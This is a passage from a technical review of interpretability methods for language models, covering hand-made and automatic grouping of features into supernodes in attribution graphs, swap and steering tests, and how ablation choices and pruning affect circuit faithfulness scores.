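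The missing influence may include alternative routes to the answer. On a similar prompt about Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B reached Austin both through the intermediate step of Texas and through shortcut paths directly from Dallas. A diagram without the shortcuts would still look coherent, but the answer would seem to depend entirely on Texas.

The Dallas diagram appears to be fairly typical in size. Patel and colleagues examined 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had annotated by hand, for prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "3 + 5 =". On average, the annotators grouped 33.7 features into 6.6 supernodes. Patel and colleagues' own graphs had around 585 features at a node threshold of 0.7. If the annotated graphs were the same size, the annotators grouped about 6% of the features, but Patel and colleagues do not report how many features those graphs had, so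 the true share could be quite different. They also give no replacement or completeness scores for the 15 diagrams.

### Is it reasonable to leave out the boring parts?

Ameisen and colleagues did not score their final diagrams because they often leave out "boring" parts on purpose, even when the model needs them. In an addition prompt, for example, some features represent little more than "this is a math problem". The model may not be able to answer without them, but they do not explain how it gets from 36 + 59 to 95. A diagram that omitted them would get a lower coverage score, even though the omission was deliberate.

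This is a good reason not to treat the highest-scoring diagram as the best explanation, but a weaker reason not to publish a score at all. Without a score, readers cannot tell whether a diagram omits a tenth of the influence or most of it. The person proposing the explanation also decides which features are boring, and may dismiss features that do not fit it.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of omission by putting all the features they examined and judged uninteresting into one extra supernode, then scoring the diagram with and without it. If adding the supernode raised the replacement score from 0.30 to 0.75, most of the missing influence would run through those features. If the score rose only to 0.35, most of that influence would still be unexplained.

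For future work, Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing a family of similar prompts and ignoring the features that are active on all of them. With addition prompts, this would remove the "math problem" features and keep those for particular numbers. But it could also remove steps that belong in the explanation, such as a feature that promotes capital cities when every prompt asks for a state capital. Feature splitting causes the opposite problem, since different features may represent the same uninteresting concept on different prompts and so would not be removed.

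Ameisen and colleagues also did not measure how coherent their supernodes are. They leave readers to judge this from the individual features, which the published graphs show.

### Labels that fit every example and are still wrong

Merging features does little harm if their differences are irrelevant to the prompt. To judge whether they are, a researcher has to know what each feature does, which proved difficult even for simple addition.

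When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of paths estimates the sum and another computes its last digit. In the last-digit paths, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. This result combines with the estimate to give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled these features using only text examples. In one case, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of what came next in the examples.

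The mistake is easy to make because every example that activates the feature fits both labels. Of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, and in 200 of those, one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Someone who sees only examples from these 200 can't tell the labels apart. They would also need a case such as 17 + 28, which ends in 5 but should not activate a "6 + 9" feature. Ameisen and colleagues could distinguish the labels because they plotted the features' activity over all 10,000 pairs.

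If the two features were in the same supernode, the diagram would lose a necessary step. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions, here one from each number. Suppose a feature reads the digits directly and is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs on these two prompts add up to the same total as its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. The feature must therefore also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although neither equals 5.

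A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore cannot get its information from the digits in one step. It needs intermediate features that recognise particular combinations of digits, such as the "6 + 9" feature in the larger sum. If a diagram merged the "6 + 9" feature with the "sum ends in 5" feature, it would show the digits producing the result directly, which the replacement model cannot do.

Intervening on different features along this path also has different effects. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "6 + 9" features' activations, the model's answers spread over a range of about 5. When they did the same to the feature for sums ending in 95, the answers spread over a wider range.

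However, such tests do not always reveal a badly chosen group. Researchers typically change all the features in a supernode at once and check whether later nodes change in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues usually also tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. A positive result is evidence that the group matters as a whole, but a few features with strong effects could produce it even if the others do something else.

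These errors are probably harder to notice outside arithmetic, because nobody can list every request a model might refuse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features grouped under labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" have more specialised roles at different depths of the model.

Even accurate labels can fail to describe how the model represents something. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition instead show separate features for particular combinations of inputs, perhaps because transcoders are not trained to preserve geometric structure. Grouping these features into a supernode such as "sums near 92" does not recover the helix.

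### How long it takes

Patel and colleagues cite the estimate of one to two hours per graph from the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. Birardi and Paulo give about two hours for an experienced researcher, and the forum post traces the same figure to a video by Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs. None of these sources describes a timed study, so the figures seem to be estimates from experience.

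For a graph with 585 features, one to two hours would allow only 6 to 12 seconds per feature. Researchers therefore have to choose quickly which small share of the features to examine closely. They are more likely to overlook members of a group, or to accept a label because it fits the first few examples.

The work also has to start again for each prompt, because a different prompt may activate different features for the same concept. By August 2025, users had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. Annotating all of them by hand would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours, or roughly four to eight years of full-time work for one person.

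## Grouping features into supernodes automatically

Three methods published or revised in 2026 group features without a human annotator, each using different evidence. Birardi and Paulo group features that are most active on the same words in a few test prompts. *ADAG* groups features that respond to the same parts of the prompt and push the output in the same direction. Patel and colleagues give a language model a short description of every feature and have it group the ones that seem related.

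### Probe prompting: where a feature is active

Birardi and Paulo call their method probe prompting. It starts from a pruned attribution graph and has five steps:

1. A language model reads the original prompt and lists the concepts that probably matter, such as the city, the state and the capital.
2. It writes four or five short test sentences, or probes, about these concepts. For a prompt about Wilmington, they include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware".
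3. The pipeline runs the model under study on each probe and records how active every feature is on every token.
4. Fixed rules use these records to give each feature a role and a name.
5. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode.

The rules depend mainly on a feature's peak, the token where it is most active. They distinguish content words from function words, which come from a list of 87 English words such as "is", "the" and "of". The pipeline checks the roles in the order below and assigns each feature the first one that fits.

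| Role | Main condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one and the same token in at least 80% of the probes | A feature for the word "iPhone" |
| Say X | Peaks on function words, in layer 7 or later | A feature active on "is" just before the answer |
| Relationship | Active across much of the sentence | A feature active throughout sentences about capitals |
| Concept | Most remaining features, usually active on several related words | A feature active on "Edward", "Hopper" and "painting" |

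A "Say X" feature takes its name from the nearest content word within seven tokens. The search runs forwards from "is" and backwards from "of", so a feature that peaks on "is" before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". The diagram leaves out features that fit no role or whose behaviour varies too much between probes.

Because the rules are explicit, a user can see why a feature is in a group. Birardi and Paulo set the thresholds by hand, but the exact values seem to matter little, since shifting any of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of the features. The number of roles is harder to justify, because standard clustering algorithms found between 8 and 13 natural clusters in the same measurements. The word list is also specific to English. On a French prompt, the method produced incoherent groups until the researchers added French function words.

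For the Dallas prompt, the pipeline places 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes. The diagram has a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the hand-made diagram of 21 features. The scores are higher because the diagram includes about 22 times as many features, and they don't measure the quality of the groups. The average supernode holds 57 features, compared with about four in the hand-made diagram.

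Eight supernodes is also unusually few for this method, which typically produces 30 to 50 per graph. Across 82 prompts, completeness averaged 0.89 and the replacement score averaged 0.69.

### Testing groups by swapping answers

Birardi and Paulo test the groups by trying to replace one answer with another. For example, the model completes "The capital of the state containing Fort Wayne is" with "Indianapolis". They suppress the groups for Indiana and its capital by multiplying their activations by −2. At the same time, they amplify the groups for Minnesota and its capital, which they take from the graph of a Minnesota prompt. The swap succeeds if the model names Saint Paul. They do not freeze the attention patterns, so the test includes effects that the attribution graph leaves out.

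Producing the right new answer is much harder than removing the original one. As a control, the researchers used random features from outside the groups, matched in number and layer. These removed the original answer in 74 to 88% of cases, depending on the subject. In three of the four subjects, the random features removed it more often than the groups did. The disappearance of an answer when a researcher disables a supernode is therefore weak evidence that the supernode's label is correct.

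The Dallas prompt has a published hand-made diagram, so it allows a direct comparison with human work. The researchers amplified features from the Dallas graph on prompts about the 49 other states, trying to make the model answer "Austin."

| Features amplified | States where the swap succeeded (of 49) | Average number amplified at once |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 |
| Hand-made groups | 38 | 4.0 |
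| 100 most influential features | 6 | 100 |
| 21 most influential features | 3 | 21 |
| 200 most influential features | 1 | 200 |
| Hand-made groups with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |

The automatic groups did about as well as the hand-made ones, but using them meant amplifying 24 times as many features. Most of the features in the automatic groups may therefore be unnecessary for the swap. Every run suppressed the original answer with automatic groups, so the hand-made groups were used for only half of the intervention.

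The table's comparison favors the groups over the most influential features, because the groups had more chances to succeed. For both the automatic and the hand-made groups, the researchers tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups and counted a success if any of them worked. They always amplified the most influential features together, though they searched for the best strength in every condition. If each combination counts separately, the success rate is 30% for the automatic groups, 26% for the hand-made groups and 12% for the 100 most influential features.

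In an earlier version of the experiment, Birardi and Paulo also used the automatic labels to divide the most influential features into subsets. Swaps using the top 21 features then succeeded for 63% of the states. The top 100 gave 69%, and the top 200 gave 82%, the same rate as with the automatic groups. Birardi and Paulo discarded this version because it gave the control condition the benefit of their labels. Its results still show that the most influential features already included the ones needed for the swap, and that the labels helped to pick them out.

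The choice of which groups to amplify matters because including some of them lowers the success rate. Across all pairs of states, amplifying the state and capital groups succeeded in 43.6% of cases, but adding the city group reduced this to 31.5%. On prompts that ask for the author of a book featuring a given character, adding the character group reduced success from 66.7% to 5.6%. This is probably because these features represent what the model reads in the prompt rather than what it should produce.

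### Swap results in four subjects

Birardi and Paulo ran swaps on four kinds of question. For the "fixed settings" column, they amplified all the groups 20-fold. For the "best settings" column, they counted a pair as successful if any combination of groups worked at any tested strength. They also gave the random features several attempts, testing three random sets per pair and searching over strengths.

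| Question | Pairs | Fixed settings | Best settings | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book featuring a character | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The results under the best settings are upper limits, because a researcher has to know the desired answer to recognise which setting works. For books, the difference between 6.7% and 77.8% comes almost entirely from leaving out the character group. The test for success is also lenient, since "Mark" alone counts as "Mark Zuckerberg". But the random features had to pass the same test, so leniency alone cannot explain the gap.

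(The paper's figures for random features on the states do not quite fit together. It also reports 4.6% for single random sets, although the best of three sets should do at least as well as one. Either figure is far below the result for the groups.)

Paintings are the weakest case. On 56 of the painting pairs, the groups succeeded in 16.1% of cases and the most influential features in 7.1%, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.23). First names such as "Claude" and "Pablo" have many meanings unrelated to painting, and the groups for the painter and the first name overlap. Error nodes are also more common in these graphs, at 17%, so any grouping method misses more of the computation.

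Some failures suggest that the labels are too broad. In one swap, amplifying the Kansas group made the model name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. In another, the group labelled "company" for the Oculus headset produced "Rift", the product's name, instead of the founder's name. Both labels look plausible, so a reader of the diagram would have no reason to suspect a problem.

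Probe prompting takes 14 to 24 minutes per graph on a single small data-centre GPU, including the time to build the graph. The swap tests need far more compute. The full set for US states took 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs.

### ADAG: what activates a feature and what it does

*ADAG*, from the team behind the neuron circuits for Llama 3.1 8B, groups neurons, although the method also works with transcoder features. The team wanted an alternative to judging a feature by the text around the token where it is active. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depend increasingly on more distant text.

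For each prompt, ADAG therefore computes two lists of numbers per neuron, which together form its attribution profile:

- **Input attribution** is how much each token in the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation. It equals the token's vector multiplied by the gradient of the activation.
- **Output contribution** is how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of each likely next token. It equals the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of that logit.

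To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists and, separately, of their output lists. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The method sets negative values to 0 and combines the two results with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

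Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas" and have an input similarity of 0.9. One promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, so their output similarity is −0.3. An ordinary average would be (0.9 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.3, which counts as evidence for grouping them. For the harmonic mean, the negative output similarity is set to 0, so the result is 0 however similar the inputs are. A low positive similarity on one side also keeps the harmonic mean low. If the output similarity were 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean would be only 0.18.

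ADAG averages these values over all prompts in which both neurons appear in the graph. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and looks for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. The researchers chose the number of groups by hand, using 64 for questions about state capitals, 20 for a set of prompts about medication and 256 for addition.

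They also used the state capitals to test which parts of the procedure matter. The results below are for 64 clusters. Variation in size is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean, so a high value means a few clusters are much larger than the rest. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons resemble their own cluster much more than the nearest other one. Opposing pairs are pairs of neurons in the same cluster that have opposite effects on every output token.

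| Method | Variation in size | Silhouette score | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised links (ADAG) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean with negative results set to 0, normalised links | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, links not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| K-means on the combined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Spectral clustering on the combined profiles | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

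The harmonic mean helps, but normalising the links matters more. Normalisation adjusts for some neurons having many more strong links than others. Without it, the clusters become very uneven and 11.7% of pairs are opposing. Two neurons with a similarity of 0 can still share a cluster, because both may have links to a third neuron, and this is more likely in a very large cluster.

The 0.0% also does not rule out milder conflicts, because two neurons that agree on one output token and disagree on the other four do not count as opposing. The silhouette score of 0.19 is low, so many neurons fit a neighbouring cluster almost as well as their own.

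### What happens when researchers change ADAG's clusters

Language models label ADAG's clusters. One model proposes descriptions of a cluster's inputs and outputs, and another predicts the cluster's scores from each description. ADAG keeps the description that gives the most accurate predictions. On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions did about as well as a human expert's for inputs (an average correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 compared with 0.65). But the language model had 20 attempts per group, and the researchers used the same measure to choose the best one.

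The labels are sometimes inconsistent. In the paper's lists for state capitals, the same cluster appears once as "Los Angeles California" and once as "state tokens".

Setting clusters to zero shows which ones matter. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. The researchers tested the 25 clusters in this graph one at a time:

- Without "capital city first token", the answer changed to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%.
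- Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7%.
- Without "capital city initiation", it fell to 87.9%.
- Without any one of the other 22 clusters, it stayed above 94%.

Several of these 22 clusters are labeled with other places, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo". They appear because ADAG clusters neurons from all the questions together. This makes the groups comparable between prompts but adds boxes that barely matter for the prompt at hand.

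A test on medical advice gave clearer results. In the prompt, a rushed user has five pills left and cannot remember which to take next. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its responses. Disabling a cluster of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%. Doubling the activations of a cluster of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt raised it to 90%. Both changes also made more responses incoherent. The incoherent share rose from 5% to 21% with the first change and to 13% with the second. Both clusters are small enough for a person to inspect every neuron.

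For addition problems, ADAG found clusters with informative labels such as "sums near 42", but neither disabling nor doubling any single cluster changed the model's answer to 18 + 24. The clusters could still be correct, because others may act as backups.

Building the circuits and profiles for 10,000 addition prompts took about six hours on four GPUs, or roughly two seconds per prompt. This excludes the time for writing the code, clustering and labeling.

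### Having a language model group the descriptions

Patel and colleagues looked for the simplest method that would produce useful groups. They worked with per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and used GPT-5 mini, a small commercial language model, for every step:

1. Describe each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.
2. Read the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, and propose groups.
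3. Assign the other features in batches of 50, or leave them ungrouped.
4. Review the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

The instructions require GPT-5 mini to keep features that represent Texas separate from features that make the model say "Texas", and to keep both separate from features that suppress it. GPT-5 mini does not receive the graph's edges or each feature's layer and token position, so it cannot check whether two features with similar descriptions affect the same later nodes on this prompt.

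Patel and colleagues compared the automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs, using two tests. In feature detection, a language model is given a description of a group and has to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to it. In text detection, the model has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate a member of the group.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Number of groups | Features per group |
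|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – | – |
| Chance | 10% | 50% | – | – | – |

Human and automatic groups score almost the same on text detection. The automatic groups score higher on feature detection, partly because that test relies on the same kind of descriptions that GPT-5 mini used to form them, whereas human annotators also consider the edges.

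The wrong options in the test also come from features that the annotator left ungrouped. Suppose a person groups five Texas features and ignores 20 others to save time. Some of those 20 may appear as wrong options even though they fit the description. The automatic method sorts every feature, so fewer of its wrong options have this problem. This may also explain why the method's score rises from about 82% with the top 200 features to 93% with all of them.

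The method usually found a known intermediate step. On 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing a given place, it produced a group for the right state or country in 97. In two of the other three, GPT-5 mini missed a relevant feature, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. GPT-5 mini is given the question and the predicted answer, so it could guess a label such as "Texas" without good evidence from the features. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because disabling these groups lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling their activations raised it.

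The cost of annotating a graph depends on how many features remain after pruning. A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05, and one with around 585 costs about $0.60. At these prices, annotating the 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia would cost between $350 and $4,200.

Low costs also let researchers search for interesting graphs instead of choosing prompts in advance. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 excerpts from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, the model under study continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The prompt does not mention water, but the graph contained groups for rivers. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

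The method's main weakness showed up in arithmetic. On about 200 addition prompts, it produced 1,885 supernodes, but only 12 had names that described a step in the calculation. Most of the names referred to a visible token, such as a digit or the plus sign, or to a general tendency to say a number. Yet on a sample of 20 graphs, these groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works.

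### Interpretability, causal effect and coverage

The three papers measure success differently. Patel and colleagues mainly report interpretability scores, which are higher for groups with a recognisable common theme. In arithmetic, a "digit 4" group is easy to recognise but does not explain how the model adds.

Swap tests and steering measure causal effect, which is closer to what a circuit diagram is supposed to show. But as with hand-made groups, a few features in a large group may produce all of its effect, and backup mechanisms in the model can hide the effect of a correct group.

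Coverage does not depend on how features are grouped. Completeness would still be 0.83 if the 458 Dallas features were randomly assigned to eight groups. Of the three papers, only Birardi and Paulo report replacement and completeness scores.

The papers also do not show which method is best overall, because they use different models, units and prompts. Patel and colleagues tested their method on both transcoder features and neurons, using the same 100 questions about capitals. It grouped 60.2% of the transcoder features but only 21.6% of the neurons, which suggests that many neurons lack a clear description. A method that relies on descriptions may therefore work better for transcoder features. With ADAG's profiles, a neuron does not need a clear meaning on its own.

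### Can a diagram with hundreds of hidden features be readable?

A diagram with eight boxes is easy to read, whether they contain 21 features in total or 458. If all 57 features in a box do the same thing on this prompt, listing them separately adds little. A reader who only wants to know that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin may be better off with the larger groups, because they leave out less of the computation.

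Readers have to trust the supernodes unless they check the features inside them. Looking at 458 features for ten seconds each would take 76 minutes, about as long as some estimates for annotating a whole graph by hand. Without checking, readers cannot tell a supernode of 57 near-duplicates from one that combines several steps of the calculation.

Some evidence suggests that the supernodes are not uniform. Birardi and Paulo compared how features shared by the graphs of two related prompts were grouped in each graph. A change of group can be appropriate, for example when a feature moves from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". But 7% of the shared features in the state graphs ended up in unrelated groups, as did 18% for products, 19% for paintings and 40% for books. The figure for books is probably too high because the software had trouble matching literary names. If 7% of the features in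 the Dallas diagram were in the wrong group, that would be about 32 features, more than the hand-made diagram contains.

Limiting the number of features makes the groups easier to check. When Patel and colleagues used only the 100 most influential features, the average group had seven features instead of 26, and the number of groups hardly changed. A person could check all 49 grouped features in under ten minutes, but the diagram would leave out about three-quarters of the features in the full version.

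## Whether a pruned graph still computes the answer as the model does

A pruned graph can reproduce a model's answer and still give a wrong picture of how the model reaches it. Suppose three parts of a model affect whether it answers "her" or "his". Part P raises the score of "her" by 3, Q raises the score of "his" by 4, and R lowers the score of "his" by 4. In the full model, Q and R cancel out, so "her" wins by 3. If ablated parts contribute nothing, a circuit that contains only P also puts "her" ahead by 3, and its faithfulness is 1. Disabling R in the full model would make "his" win by 1, but a reader of the circuit would conclude that Q and R don't matter.

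The replacement and completeness scores both describe the replacement model, which may work differently from the original model. A high score on either therefore does not show that the pruned graph computes the answer as the original model does.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compares seven circuit studies published between 2020 and 2023, no two of which used the same ablation procedure. Some ablated whole nodes, and others ablated single edges or paths. They also differed in the replacement value they used and in whether they ablated at every token position or only at some.

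The researchers then retested the manual circuit for the John and Mary task. The original study replaced the nodes outside the circuit with averages over other prompts and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's score. The retest ablated edges instead, which is arguably a closer test because the circuit is defined by its edges. The median score was well above 100% when edges were ablated only at the token positions that the circuit specifies. Inserting values from individual corrupted prompts gave lower scores than inserting averages, and ablating at every position lowered them again. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%. If the original study had found a score that low, it might have chosen different edges.

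The percentage of the model's score that a circuit recovers also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.0. The original study averaged the scores first, which here gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The second method also gave much higher results on the real circuit.

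The scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's score was close to zero. A circuit that matches the model on average may therefore fail on many individual prompts. The researchers recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

They also argue that a set of prompts alone does not determine the best circuit. One of their examples is a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One attention head depends on information about each token's position, which is the same on every prompt. Replacing this information with its value from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge that carries it looks unnecessary, but replacing it with zero breaks the model, which makes the same edge look essential.

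This explains why ACDC seemed to do poorly on the compiled transformers when it used corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues had compared its results with the circuits that zero ablation requires. ACDC's results were perfect when compared with the circuits that corrupted prompts require.

Whether to replace the pruned parts with zeros or averages depends on what the circuit should explain. On the John and Mary task, zeros are suitable if a researcher wants to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and averages if they take that mechanism for granted and only want to know how the model picks the name.

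Many later studies use values from a corrupted prompt, which keep the activations close to their normal range. Examples include the work of Hanna and colleagues, the *MIB* benchmark, and *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). Bayat Makou and colleagues also use corrupted prompts, but repeat their main tests with averages and zeros. Depending on the model, their circuits' mean accuracy was 42 to 96% with corrupted prompts, but only 14 to 68% with averages. With zeros, accuracy in the larger models fell almost to chance. It is not surprising that the circuits did best with corrupted prompts, since the search had used them too.

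### Keeping only the chosen edges

The result of a faithfulness test also depends on which parts of the model are left intact. Suppose ACDC keeps the edge from head A to head B and deletes A's edges to 50 other nodes. In an edge-level test, only A's edge to B carries its clean value. In a source-level test, all of A's outgoing edges do, because A is the source of at least one kept edge, so information can reach the output along routes that aren't in the circuit.

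Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on a copying task. The model reads a series of unrelated words, such as A B C D followed by ten others, then sees A B C again and should continue with D. The researchers used five models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran ACDC on words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and on a mixed set. Three runs per model and word set gave 75 circuits.

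For each model, they then took the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of words. In the largest model, this shared core gave the right word only 12% of the time in the edge-level test but about 97% of the time in the source-level test, which is the difference of 85 percentage points mentioned earlier. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points.

Whole circuits leave less room for such inflation. In the four larger models, they kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy using only their own edges, so leaving extra edges intact could add no more than about 20 points unless the circuit outperformed the model. The source-level test is most misleading for incomplete circuits, which are the most important ones to detect.

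### Many circuits for one mechanism

The circuits for rare and common words looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average only 37% of the edges that appeared in either one. One could easily conclude that the model copies rare words differently from common ones.

However, two runs on the same band, with fresh samples of words, shared only 39%. The circuits also worked on words from other bands. In the largest model, they averaged 88% accuracy on the band they came from and 86% on the others.

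Bayat Makou and colleagues confirmed this with a test that does not use the circuits. They took the model's internal activations at the last position of one prompt and inserted them into its run on another prompt. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The results were almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

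They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations showed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised table on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

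The circuits for different frequency bands are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers' explanation is that the rarer-word circuits are somewhat larger and contain most of the other circuits' edges. A smaller study of verb agreement also found that circuits worked well across bands, but in four of its five models, circuits for common words transferred better than circuits for rarer ones.

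A single ACDC circuit is therefore one of several subgraphs that can do the task, so calling it "the" mechanism is risky. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs on the same band. Some edges may be in a circuit only because ACDC dropped an equally good backup. The researchers recommend running ACDC at least three times and keeping only the edges that most runs select.

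It is unclear how much of this variation comes from the search and how much from redundancy in the model. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the edges outside a circuit do not seem to contain a complete second route. The alternative routes probably share some essential edges and differ elsewhere.

### Several mechanisms in one circuit

Conversely, a single faithful circuit can combine largely unrelated mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two tasks and used EAP-IG to search for one circuit. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model gets a prompt placing the key in box D and the rose in box C, and must output what box D contains. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

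| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity binding circuits each fail on the other's task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two. The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, and you can see that it combines two mechanisms from its edges but not from its scores. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity binding circuit, and 28% with both, while the remaining 2% are in neither.

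A dataset for a single task may be as mixed as one that combines addition and boxes. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with two or three people in the John and Mary sentences, and found a circuit for each variant. They then took 136 pairs of variants and tested each circuit on the other variant's prompts. Both circuits worked in 43 pairs, only one worked in 86, and neither worked in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for naming the first item in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

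Two circuits may share a mechanism even if one fails on the other's prompts, because pruning to 5% of the edges may remove some that the model uses for both variants but that only one strictly needs. Still, testing circuits on each other's prompts is more informative than counting their shared edges, which would have led to the wrong conclusion about the Pythia circuits.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They score every edge separately for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find one circuit per cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about where the model's computation differs, not as established mechanisms.

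### Pruning against an adversary

The usual faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, but ablating only some of those parts can give a different result. In the opening example, ablating Q and R together leaves the answer unchanged, while ablating R alone reverses it. With 1,000 parts outside the circuit, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to test.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use an adversary to look for the most damaging combinations. They split the weight matrices of a small language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces called subcomponents, which add up to the original weights, and use these as nodes instead of attention heads or transcoder features. About 10,000 subcomponents are in use, and on average 205 matter at each token position.

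To explain a single prediction, they prune these subcomponents further. The plain version of the procedure has three steps:

1. Give each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply each subcomponent by its importance, run the model and record the probability of the right word.
3. Adjust the importances to make them as small as possible while keeping this probability high.

The adversarial version changes the second step by letting each subcomponent take any strength between its importance and 1, so one with an importance of 0 may be off, fully on or anything in between. Some runs use random strengths, and in others an optimiser searches for the strengths that damage the prediction most. The procedure can discard a subcomponent only if the prediction holds up under these strengths.

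The difference in size is large. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the results for the pruned graphs. In the plain test, subcomponents keep the strengths that pruning gave them. In the adversarial test, the optimiser chooses from the permitted strengths.

| Pruning method | Subcomponents | Probability of "her", plain test | Probability of "her", adversarial test |
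|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Random strengths | 14 | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial strengths | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same two pathways are the strongest in the larger graph, and the six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so this explanation is not false, but it is incomplete. The full model must also suppress the computations that would favour other words, and these six subcomponents do not do this.

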